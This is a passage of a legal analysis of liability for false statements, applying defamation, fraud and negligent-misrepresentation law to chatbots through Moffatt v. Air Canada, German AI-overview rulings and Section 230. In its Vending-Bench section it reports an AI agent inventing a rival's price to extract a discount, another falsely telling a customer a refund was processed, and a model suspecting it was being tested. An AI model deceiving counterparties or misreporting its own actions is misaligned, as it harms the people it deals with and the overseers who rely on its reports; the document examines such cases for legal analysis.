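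The actual malice rule has critics on the Supreme Court, but too few to change it. In June 2026 the Court refused to hear law professor Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN. Only Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented, as Quinn reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*. The appeals court had ruled for CNN because the evidence pointed to what it called the reporters' "sincere—if mistaken or even overwrought—belief", according to the ABA Journal.

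### Negligence and strict liability

Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine falsely linked Gertz to communism. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that he was not a public figure (none of the prospective jurors had heard of him) and did not have to prove actual malice. States may choose their own standard for private plaintiffs as long as it requires some fault, and most have chosen negligence.

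The justices gave two reasons for treating private people more generously. Officials and celebrities can usually get a reply into the press, though the Court conceded that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". More important, they have mostly chosen public life and its risks, while private people have not. But a private plaintiff who doesn't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, or was reckless about its truth, can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and distress as well as lost money, and can't recover punitive damages.

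These limits may matter in the case of Kai Spears, a former college basketball player whom the *New York Times* wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded him $9.25 million. Kennedy (2026), in *Times v. Sullivan*, notes that $7.5 million of this was punitive and expects the newspaper to appeal. Under *Gertz*, negligence alone could not support the punitive damages.

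At common law a publisher was liable for a defamatory error however careful he had been. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Gertz*, wanted to let states keep that rule. He argued that a publisher who circulates a falsehood is never without fault, because nobody required him to publish it. This is a serious argument about fairness, because someone must bear the loss even when neither party was careless, and only the publisher chose to take the risk. The majority rejected strict liability because, as in *Sullivan*, it feared that publishers would censor themselves. English libel law still starts from strict liability, but Parliament has added defences, including one for people who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. Consumer protection law also largely ignores intent, but for different reasons.

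### Proving what a speaker thought

Few speakers admit that they lied, so courts infer it from the circumstances. Lord Herschell refused to accept "blindfold" what the tramway directors said they had believed, and asked whether a reasonable man with their knowledge would have been likely to believe it. Reasonableness is evidence of belief even where it is not the legal test, and a claimed belief may be so baseless that a court concludes the speaker never held it.

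Motive can be evidence in the same way. Most of the directors had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, so Lord Herschell was inclined to judge them severely. But one director, a barrister named Wilde, had taken none, and he had understood the company's rights as the others did. A general who reported on the line to the Board of Trade had also made the same mistake. This suggested that the mistake was easy to make honestly.

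Under *St. Amant*, a publisher is unlikely to persuade a jury that he acted in good faith if he made the story up, took it from an unverified anonymous phone call, or printed something so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it. Obvious reasons to distrust an informant can also be evidence of recklessness. A denial by the subject of the story is weaker evidence. The Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026) describes President Trump's suit against the *Wall Street Journal* over a birthday letter to Jeffrey Epstein that Trump called a fake. A federal judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that if a denial were enough to show actual malice, public figures could stop any story by denying it. Trump has appealed.

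Prosecutors can also rely on contradictory statements under oath. If a witness swears in March that a traffic light was red and in June that it was green, at least one statement must be false. Under section 1623(c) of the United States Code, prosecutors need not prove which, provided that both were material and fall within the time limit for prosecution. The contradiction does not prove that the witness was dishonest, because she may have changed her mind, so the statute allows a defence of honest belief.

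Older perjury law made falsity harder to prove. Under the two-witness rule, the prosecution had to support one witness's word with a second witness or other evidence, because otherwise the jury had only one oath against another. Congress dropped this requirement for court testimony in 1970, but not for prosecutions under the general perjury statute.

Speakers can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth. Lord Herschell wrote that a man who "shut his eyes to the facts", or purposely avoided asking about them, was as fraudulent as one who knew the truth. American courts apply a similar doctrine of wilful blindness, which generally requires that the person thought a fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This is compatible with *St. Amant*, where a mere failure to investigate was not enough to prove recklessness. An editor who doesn't call a source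 because she is busy is careless, but one who doesn't call because she expects the source to undermine the story is deliberately avoiding the truth.

The Court required proof of actual malice with "convincing clarity" in *Sullivan*, and clear and convincing proof in *Gertz*. If jurors thought it 60% likely that an editor doubted her story, that would meet the ordinary civil standard but probably not this one. Appeal judges also review the evidence of actual malice themselves instead of simply trusting the jury.

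### What a company can know

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it what its people know. This is easy when an employee lies in the course of his work, because his employer is normally liable. It is hard when one person in the company makes a false statement and a different person knows the truth.

In *Sullivan*, the *Times* had news stories in its own files that contradicted an advertisement it published, and nobody had checked them. The Court held that the presence of the stories did not mean that the *Times* "knew" the advertisement was false, because the required state of mind had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. Those people had relied on the good reputation of the sponsors and on a letter from A. Philip Randolph, a respected labour leader, and their failure to check was at worst negligent.

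English courts have taken a similar view of fraud. In *Armstrong v Strain*, a case considered in *ECO3*, the owner of a bungalow knew that it had subsidence. His agent, who did not know this, recommended it to the buyer. The court refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's words, because neither man had been dishonest. The result would have been different if the owner had hidden the subsidence from the agent so that the agent would mislead buyers.

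Under the rival theory, often called collective knowledge, a company knows the sum of what its employees know. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this theory in 1987, when it upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the jury could treat the bank as knowing all of it. Supporters argue that a company could otherwise protect itself by dividing up its work so that no one employee knows all the relevant facts. Opponents reply that combining what several innocent employees know does not create a guilty state of mind, and that in a large firm somebody nearly always knows the fact that would have corrected a mistake.

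The objection is stronger for fraud than for bank reporting. A bank with a legal duty to report must bring the relevant facts together, so it makes sense to judge it on all of them. Fraud is an accusation of dishonesty, but a firm whose departments didn't share information has usually just been negligent. A middle course is for the court to infer that some responsible person must have known, even if the plaintiff can't name that person. If a carmaker announced that it had sold a million cars when it had sold none, a court could safely infer that a senior manager knew. The choice between these approaches will matter to AI companies because their staff seldom see a chatbot's answer before the customer does.

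### One sentence, four speakers

Suppose Marsh's garage passed its safety inspection last year, but four people say it failed. The first, a liar, owns a rival garage and has seen the certificate. The second, a gossip, is repeating what he heard from a customer he thinks is unreliable. The third, a clerk who works for the inspectors, read the wrong line of the register. The fourth, a careful person, read the right line and telephoned to confirm it, but the register was wrong.

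The table applies only when each law's other requirements are met, such as an oath for perjury or a listener's financial loss for fraud.

| Speaker | Perjury | Fraud | Defamation, if Marsh is a public figure | Defamation, if Marsh is a private person | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Careless clerk | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
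| Careful person | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The gossip's position under perjury law depends on which statute the prosecutor uses. If he swears to a rumour he distrusts, the general statute seems to apply, because it depends on whether the witness believed what he swore. The court-testimony statute requires a knowingly false declaration, which would be harder to prove because he didn't know whether the rumour was false.

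The gossip and the clerk behaved in much the same way, since both repeated something false without checking it. If Marsh were the town's mayor, his case would depend on evidence that the gossip doubted the story, such as a message calling his source a fantasist. A jury could likewise find the clerk reckless, rather than careless, if a colleague had warned her that she was reading the wrong line and she had carried on anyway.

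The careful person is liable only under strict liability. Marsh may lose as many customers because of her as because of the liar, but in most American states he could not recover damages from her.

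## Materiality, reliance and harm in fraud and misrepresentation

A deliberate lie is not always fraud, because the law usually also requires materiality, reliance and loss. These requirements matter for chatbots because chatbots can produce enormous numbers of falsehoods, most of which do very little harm to any one person.

### The elements of civil fraud

Suppose a dealer turns back a car's odometer from 140,000 miles to 40,000 and sells the car for $12,000. To win damages for fraud in most American states, the buyer has to prove that

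1. the dealer made a false representation of fact,
2. the fact was material,
3. he knew the representation was false or was reckless about it (scienter),
4. he intended her to act on it,
5. she justifiably relied on it, and
6. she suffered a loss as a result.

An odometer reading is a representation even if the dealer never mentions the mileage. A promise is harder to treat as a representation because it concerns the future. It counts as fraud only if the speaker intended to break it when he made it, because then he misstated his present intention.

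Justifiable reliance is a fairly easy standard to meet. A buyer of land may accept the seller's word that there is no mortgage on it, even if she could easily check the public register across the street. But she can't rely on a statement that she knows or can easily see is false, so the car buyer would probably lose if she had noticed 130,000 miles recorded in the service book.

There are two ways to measure her loss. Suppose the car is worth $7,000 but would have been worth $13,000 with the lower mileage.

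- Out-of-pocket loss: $12,000 paid − $7,000 received = $5,000
- Lost bargain: $13,000 promised − $7,000 received = $6,000

English courts measure a defrauded buyer's damages by her out-of-pocket loss, which is the price she paid minus what the item was actually worth. Most American states allow her to recover the difference between what the item was actually worth and what it would have been worth if the seller's statement had been true. If she bought a car that was worth exactly what she paid, her out-of-pocket loss would be zero, though she might still be able to cancel the sale and get her money back.

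### What criminal fraud leaves out

The main U.S. federal fraud statutes punish anyone who uses the mail, electronic communications or a bank in a "scheme or artifice to defraud". In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court considered which elements of civil fraud that phrase includes. Ellis Neder, a Florida property developer, had obtained bank loans using inflated land values, and the trial judge told the jury not to consider whether his falsehoods were material. The government argued that an intent to deceive was enough, even if the lie could not have influenced anybody.

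The justices disagreed because, although none of the statutes mentions materiality, "fraud" already had a settled legal meaning that included it when Congress passed the first of them in 1872. The justices did not require proof of reliance or damage, because Congress had prohibited the scheme and not just the completed fraud. A dealer who advertises ten cars with false mileage and sells none of them can therefore go to prison, although nobody could sue him for damages.

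Under the usual test, a falsehood is material if it could have influenced the body hearing it. The Court also quoted two alternative tests from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. A fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do, or if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular listener considers it important. So a dealer who falsely tells a devoted football fan that her favourite player once owned a car has made a material statement, even if most buyers wouldn't care.

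Materiality requires only that a lie could influence a decision, not that anyone actually relied on it. This difference came up again after the Supreme Court returned Neder's case to the appeals court, which upheld his convictions. The appeals court concluded that a lie can be material even when its victim knows it is a lie. This follows from the definition, since a lie can be capable of influencing a lender even if one particular lender sees through it. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Neder then asked the Supreme Court to decide the question, but it declined to hear the case.

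### Fraud without a loss

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha, a painting company that won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station. The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation required bidders to give six or seven per cent of the work to a business owned by disadvantaged people. Kousisis said that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one such business, Markias. Alpha instead bought the supplies from its usual suppliers, who sent their invoices through Markias, which added a few per cent and passed them on. Markias earned about $170,000 for this paperwork. Alpha did the painting well and made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

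In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld wire-fraud convictions, rejecting Kousisis's argument that he had not defrauded the state because it received the painting work it paid for. The wire-fraud statute covers schemes to "obtain" money by false pretences, and a person who gives something of equal value in return has still obtained the money. The Court also rejected his argument that the common law required an economic loss. It found that the common law required one for damages in deceit, but generally not when a victim wanted to cancel a contract or when the state prosecuted someone for false pretences. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury in such cases as spending money in reliance on lies.

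This makes materiality the main limit on the crime, but the Court did not decide how demanding the requirement is. The government favoured the Restatement test. Kousisis wanted a stricter one, under which a lie is material only if it goes to the essence of the bargain, but he had not contested that his own lies were material. Suppose a decorator wins a job by falsely telling a widow that he served in her late husband's regiment, then paints her house well at the market price. If he knew that the regiment mattered to her, his lie is material under the Restatement test. It probably isn't material under the stricter test, because it doesn't concern the paintwork she was buying.

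The justices who wrote separately disagreed about these limits. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that the lie about Markias was material. According to The Federal Docket's *Kousisis v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, May 2025)*, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that the wire-fraud statute could be used to prosecute victimless crimes, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor preferred a narrower version of the theory. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright calls the law of materiality "deeply unsettled" in *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud*.

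The stricter test would keep ordinary sales talk out of the criminal courts, which matters when the maximum sentence is 20 years. But judges would have to decide what a bargain is essentially about, even though buyers are entitled to care about things that judges consider marginal. Kousisis's lie is hard to call marginal, because his contracts made a breach of the requirement grounds for termination.

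### Careless statements

After *Derry v Peek*, an honest but careless speaker in England could not usually be sued successfully unless he had a contract with the listener. In 1963, however, the House of Lords held in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* that a bank could owe a duty of care to a stranger who relied on its opinion of a customer's finances. The bank still won, because it had given the opinion "without responsibility". Courts elsewhere developed similar rules, now known as negligent misrepresentation. American courts tend to apply theirs more narrowly, mainly to people who supply information in the course of business to guide others in their transactions.

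| Element | Civil fraud | Federal wire fraud | Negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | False or a half-truth | False or a half-truth | Untrue, inaccurate or misleading |
| Materiality | Yes | Yes | Usually part of reliance |
| Fault | Knowledge or recklessness | Intent to defraud | Lack of reasonable care |
| Duty of care | No | No | Yes |
| Reliance | Justifiable | No | Reasonable |
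| Loss | Yes | No, but the scheme must aim at money or property | Yes |

The claim in the last column is the most promising for a customer misled by a chatbot, because she doesn't have to prove that anybody knew the statement was false. She does have to show that the speaker owed her a duty of care.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page where the airline said it gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of $1,630.36 Canadian and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline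 later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. The airline offered three defences. First, it said it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Second, the airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but it couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. Third, it relied on terms in its tariff, but this defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

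The tribunal found each element proved. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer was wrong. Moffatt's questions about the discount and persistent requests for a refund showed reasonable reliance on that answer. Moffatt also paid more than the reduced fare.

Carelessness is the weakest of these findings. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had given it no information about how the chatbot worked or was tested, so the tribunal inferred carelessness almost directly from the error. If other tribunals do the same, businesses will face something close to strict liability for what their chatbots tell customers about the business's terms. This may be fair, because a company can check its chatbot's answers against its policy much more easily than a customer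 can, but it would make the word "negligent" rather misleading.

Moffatt had been told by telephone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. With taxes and charges, the two flights would have cost $979.48 at that fare, so the tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between that and what he had paid. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The calculation is slightly odd because damages for misrepresentation should put the customer where he would have been without the false statement, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not then have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Awarding the discount that the chatbot had promised is closer to enforcing a contract. A simpler justification for the award is that Moffatt could presumably have applied for the reduced fare before flying if he had been correctly informed.

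The decision is better known than its legal weight justifies. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. On a mailing list for law scholars, Steve Hedley called the analysis rather superficial. In the same discussion, Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether the missing contract terms would have been enforceable against a consumer, which the tribunal never had to decide. The decision was still the standard example more than two years later. PYMNTS's overview *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) traces companies' legal exposure for invented policies back to it. Disputes this small seldom reach a court that publishes its reasons, so the lack of a more authoritative ruling is not very surprising.

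### Statement B

In statement B, a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop's policy excludes. If the customer asked before buying, her case is much like Moffatt's. Suppose she paid $200 for a coat because she believed she could return it, and could now resell it for only $120. Her damages for negligent misrepresentation would be about $80. If a court instead treated the chatbot's promise as part of the contract of sale, she could return the coat and get the whole $200 back without proving that anyone was careless.

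Timing could defeat the first claim. If she asked the chatbot only after buying the coat, its answer didn't lead her to buy it, and she has probably lost nothing by believing the answer unless, for example, she missed the manufacturer's own deadline for returns while waiting for the shop. Reliance also fails when a promise is absurd. In 2023 a user got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar, but he could hardly have claimed that he took the offer seriously.

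Fraud fits much less well, because nobody at the shop knew what the chatbot would say. If managers read complaints about the invented refunds and left the chatbot running because it was good for sales, they would know it was misleading customers, and each later sale would look more like deliberate deception.

### An agent that invents a price

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs of how AI agents behave in business, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance, which is its score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one run in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The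 new supplier matched the false price.

If a human buyer had sent that email, most of the elements of civil fraud would be easy to prove. Another supplier's price is a fact, and it matters to a seller deciding how far to cut a price. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented a rival's higher offer for the premises. The buyer would have known the real price, since he had just paid it, and his only reason to mention the false one would have been to get a discount. The supplier relied on the false price by matching it.

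It is less certain that the supplier lost money. If it could have sold the sodas for $1.20, it lost 20 cents on each, but if the market price was $1.00, it may have lost nothing. For wire fraud, this wouldn't matter after *Kousisis*, but the dispute over materiality would. One argument against materiality is that a rival's price is not part of the bargain, and the supplier received the money it agreed to accept. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that misleading people about negotiating positions was not wire fraud. A prosecutor might still succeed, because an invented price is more specific than a bluff about how much a buyer will pay.

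For the agent, it is hard to establish knowledge, intent and who the defendant is. Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. That rule is sensible for testers, but it doesn't settle whether the model knew anything in the legal sense. Some models also suspect they are being tested, which complicates intent. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, realised it was being tested and suspected that its trading partners were fake. A person who believes that nobody real is reading his email can hardly intend to deceive the reader.

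A real supplier would have to sue the company running the agent, since the agent has no legal personality and no money. Employers are normally liable for an employee's fraud, but that rule depends on the employee having committed fraud. The operator may have known nothing about the email, although an operator who told the agent to do "whatever it takes" would be in a weaker position. Negligent misrepresentation might not help the supplier either, because courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care between businesses bargaining with each other. Lying was not necessary for a good score, since GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, made an average of $15,515, while Opus 5.5 made $9,235.

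The suppliers in this test were simulated, so nobody lost anything. Andon Labs published a test with real customers in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon promised those customers things it did not yet have. As with a human trader, whether such a promise is fraudulent depends partly on whether the agent had a realistic plan to deliver.

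### Small falsehoods told to millions

*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that, in an earlier Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. The unofficial site Claude World puts the refund at $3.50. A real customer would have had a good complaint, but the sum would have been too small to make it worth pursuing.

The same problem can occur on a far larger scale. Suppose a popular chatbot wrongly tells ten million people that their dishwasher needs two tablets per wash, and each of them wastes 50 cents before finding out. The total loss is $5 million. But a person will normally sue only if

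chance of winning × loss > cost of suing

and Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were $125, or 250 times what each user lost. American class actions allow many people to combine their claims, but courts often refuse them in fraud cases because each member has to show that she personally relied on the statement. A chatbot makes this harder by giving each user a slightly different answer.

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges even if no victim sues, and wire fraud requires no loss. If the tablet manufacturer had secretly paid for the false advice, prosecutors could charge those responsible, however little each customer lost. A provider that lied about its chatbot's error rate to sell subscriptions might commit wire fraud even if the product was worth the price. The gap is therefore mainly for careless falsehoods, where nobody had a dishonest scheme, and for falsehoods that cause harm other than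 financial loss. A user who forms a false belief about history, or wastes an hour on bad instructions, usually has no claim under any of these laws.

The law has good reasons to leave such small errors alone. Trials are expensive, and a legal system that tried to compensate every 50-cent loss would spend far more than it recovered. Friends, newspapers and search engines also give people wrong information, and a chatbot that is wrong about dishwashers may save its users money by being right about many other things. A provider that feared liability for every minor error might have its chatbot refuse to answer useful questions. Users can also switch to a more accurate competitor.

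Competition works poorly, though, when users never discover the mistake. Gossip and lost trust do little either, because most users of a chatbot don't know one another and can't see that millions of others received the same bad advice. The provider can see much more, and one correction may fix the error for everyone. If a $100,000 correction would prevent a $5 million loss, it is well worth making, but a provider that expects no lawsuits has little financial reason to pay for it.

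The argument against private lawsuits over tiny losses seems right, but it doesn't justify ignoring their total. A public regulator can add up the losses and order one correction without compensating ten million people. Wachter and colleagues would go further and place a legal duty on AI providers to limit careless speech, including falsehoods whose harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue.

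## Whose statement a chatbot's answer is

A person who sues over a false statement can normally identify the speaker and show that he presented it as fact. Both are harder with a chatbot, because several parties contribute to an answer, none of them chooses its exact words, and many products warn users that answers may be wrong.

### Five possible speakers

Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, list the parties involved with a language model: the people who wrote its source texts, the companies that build the model and offer it to the public, and the users who question it. If we count the model itself and separate the provider from the deployer, a chatbot's answer could be the statement of any of five parties.

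The answer is most literally the model's statement, since the model composed it. But nobody can sue a model, and a tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate entity. If courts accepted that argument, a company could escape liability for almost any statement by having software make it.

A chatbot's false statement can plausibly be attributed to the people who wrote its source texts only when the falsehood started with them, and often it didn't. In 2025 Google's AI summaries named a Sydney newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer of a three-year-old girl who went missing in 1970, according to UTS (2026). The newspaper had only credited the illustrator for a picture that accompanied a story about the case.

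A user can also be the real author. If he tells a chatbot to write that his accountant is a thief and then posts the result as news, he is responsible for it. German judges addressed the user's role in a copyright case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a state legal database, the company was liable because it controlled the model's output. Control can pass to a user who provokes a particular output, but not to one who only enters simple prompts.

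That usually leaves two companies, the provider and the deployer. The provider trained the model and decided how much guessing to tolerate. The deployer made the model available to customers, gave it instructions and hopes to profit from the conversation. Both can be responsible for the same sentence, as a newspaper and its reporter can.

### The Munich ruling

Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, to stop making several false claims about two publishers. One runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the other publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January someone had searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google displayed an "AI overview" above the usual links. A language model composes these overviews from search results.

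The overview began "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and included claims that they lured customers into subscriptions, demanded payment twice and kept changing their names. A second overview, six days later, added a claim that they billed for telephone calls that had never taken place. The first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers.

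The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February the overview was still much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

German law recognizes two kinds of liability for such an interference with someone's rights. A direct interferer causes it by his own conduct, while an indirect interferer knowingly contributes to someone else's conduct. Neither has to be at fault to be liable, according to the official German text of LG München I (2026). Since 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has treated search engines as indirect interferers when they only make other people's pages easy to find. They have to act only after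 somebody points out a specific and obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews deserved the same privilege.

The Munich judges held that Google was a direct interferer because the overviews were its own content. The model had summarised the results in new words and arranged them under headings such as "Typical Scams", followed by advice on what to do. Most importantly, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and was the only party that could influence its algorithms.

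The judges then examined the reasons for the search-engine privilege and found that they did not apply. One reason is that the internet would be unusable without search engines, but users can manage with links and no overview. Another is that a search engine can't investigate millions of strangers' websites, but Google could at least compare its overview with the pages it had used, without contacting anybody. The judges also pointed out that the privilege would leave victims without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made, and Google would owe them nothing unless the violation was obvious.

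The argument from checking seems stronger than the one from necessity. If people come to rely on generated answers as they once relied on links, overviews may start to look essential too, but Google would still be able to compare an answer with its sources.

The ruling left open whether a duty to check arises only after somebody complains. The judges thought it might, but they didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more in practice than the question of authorship. A company that only has to respond to complaints can run a fallible system fairly safely, whereas one liable from the first false answer has to prevent errors in advance.

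The judges also separated facts from opinions. They treated the charge of dubious business practices as an opinion, but found it unlawful because it rested on an invented connection with other firms. They gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and couldn't. The publishers lost on two points. An alleged link with a debt-collection agency was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and another accusation appeared in neither overview, though readers might have inferred it.

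The court granted a preliminary injunction, not damages. It did so even though the overview had since changed, because the system might produce the claims again and Google had not given a binding promise to prevent this. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention of its managers, and must pay 80% of the costs. The order also applies outside Germany. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

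### Other German decisions

Two weeks earlier, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm had decided an easier case about a deployer. Two doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" run Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company. In April 2025, the chatbot on its website said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. The doctors hold no specialist qualification, and the website itself had never claimed that they did.

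Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers were therefore not the company's conduct. The judges rejected this in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. They regarded the chatbot as a technical tool and not a third party. Aesthetify had set the limits within which it worked, and after the complaint had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. An easy repair doesn't prove that the company could have foreseen the error, but the judges also found it obvious that patients would ask about the doctors' qualifications.

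DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the decision consistent with *Moffatt* and takes the two cases as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The Hamm judges allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the decision was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

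In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, to stop claiming that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. Grok's account on X had published the claim, and Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the conversation was publicly accessible. In the same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused an injunction over a Google AI overview about a medical procedure. PPC Land reports that the court found the text was not false when read as a whole, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview.

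German courts are converging less clearly than Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* concludes from these four decisions. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's claim over AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user realises that an AI overview is just a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. They also thought the content depended on what third parties had published and that Google did not steer it.

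The two outcomes are compatible. The perfume company relied mainly on trade mark law, which required it to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Berlin case also concerned summaries of what other websites advertised, whereas the Munich overviews contained claims that no website had made. But the judges plainly disagreed about what users think they are reading and how much Google controls it. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, warning that providers may suppress too much if every generated answer counts as their own statement. That is a real drawback, but suppression is easier to justify for claims the AI made up, because removing them takes nothing away from what other people have published.

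### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which has no exact German equivalent, bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider". Congress passed it after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Under Section 230, a forum's operator is generally not liable for a member's libel, even if it knowingly leaves the libel up. This protection is much broader than the German privilege, which ends when the search engine learns of an obvious violation.

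The protection covers only other people's information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So the dispute over chatbots is whether the company behind the model helped create the false sentence.

Supporters of protection argue that a model contributes nothing of its own because it only processes other people's text in response to a user's question. Courts have long protected automated processing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search result had put his name right after the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case on the same page of court decisions. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google's software had chosen the extract. Supporters might describe an AI overview as a longer extract. They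 also fear that small companies would not dare to offer chatbots if every error could lead to a lawsuit.

The argument against protection is that nobody else supplied the sentence. In *O'Kroley*, every word was in the source, and Google had only shortened it. When a model invents a conviction for an accountant, the accusation has no outside source. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and a company whose model made up the accusation has contributed all of it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the statute's two main authors, have said that it does not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so are not protected. The Court decided that case without ruling on the point.

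The case against Section 230 protection seems much stronger for statements a chatbot invents. Section 230 was meant to spare companies from policing what strangers write, but an invented statement comes from the provider's own model. Protection would also leave the victim with nobody to sue, the gap that troubled the Munich judges.

The shop rents its model, so it might argue that Statement B, the invented refund promise, came from "another" content provider, the model's maker. If that argument succeeded, the shop would escape liability for a promise made in its own name to its own customer. The argument should fail, because the shop put the chatbot there to speak for it and probably wrote some of its instructions, which makes the shop responsible for the promise at least "in part".

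### Quotations, summaries and inventions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all chatbot answers alike. Suppose a chatbot gives one of three answers about the accountant in statement A. The first quotes a newspaper article that wrongly reports a conviction, the second accurately summarises that article, and the third reports a conviction that no source mentions.

| Answer | Who else made the false claim | Likely German position | Likely position under Section 230 |
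|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The newspaper | Close to a search result, so liability only after notice | Protected |
| Accurate summary | The newspaper | Disputed | Arguable |
| Invention | Nobody | The provider's own statement | Not protected |

The summary is the hardest case because the wording is new but the accusation isn't, and the accountant can still sue the newspaper. The Munich judges relied on both the new wording and the new claims, but gave more weight to the claims. If new wording alone were enough, a provider would be responsible for every faithful paraphrase, and the law would oddly encourage it to reduce its risk by copying articles word for word.

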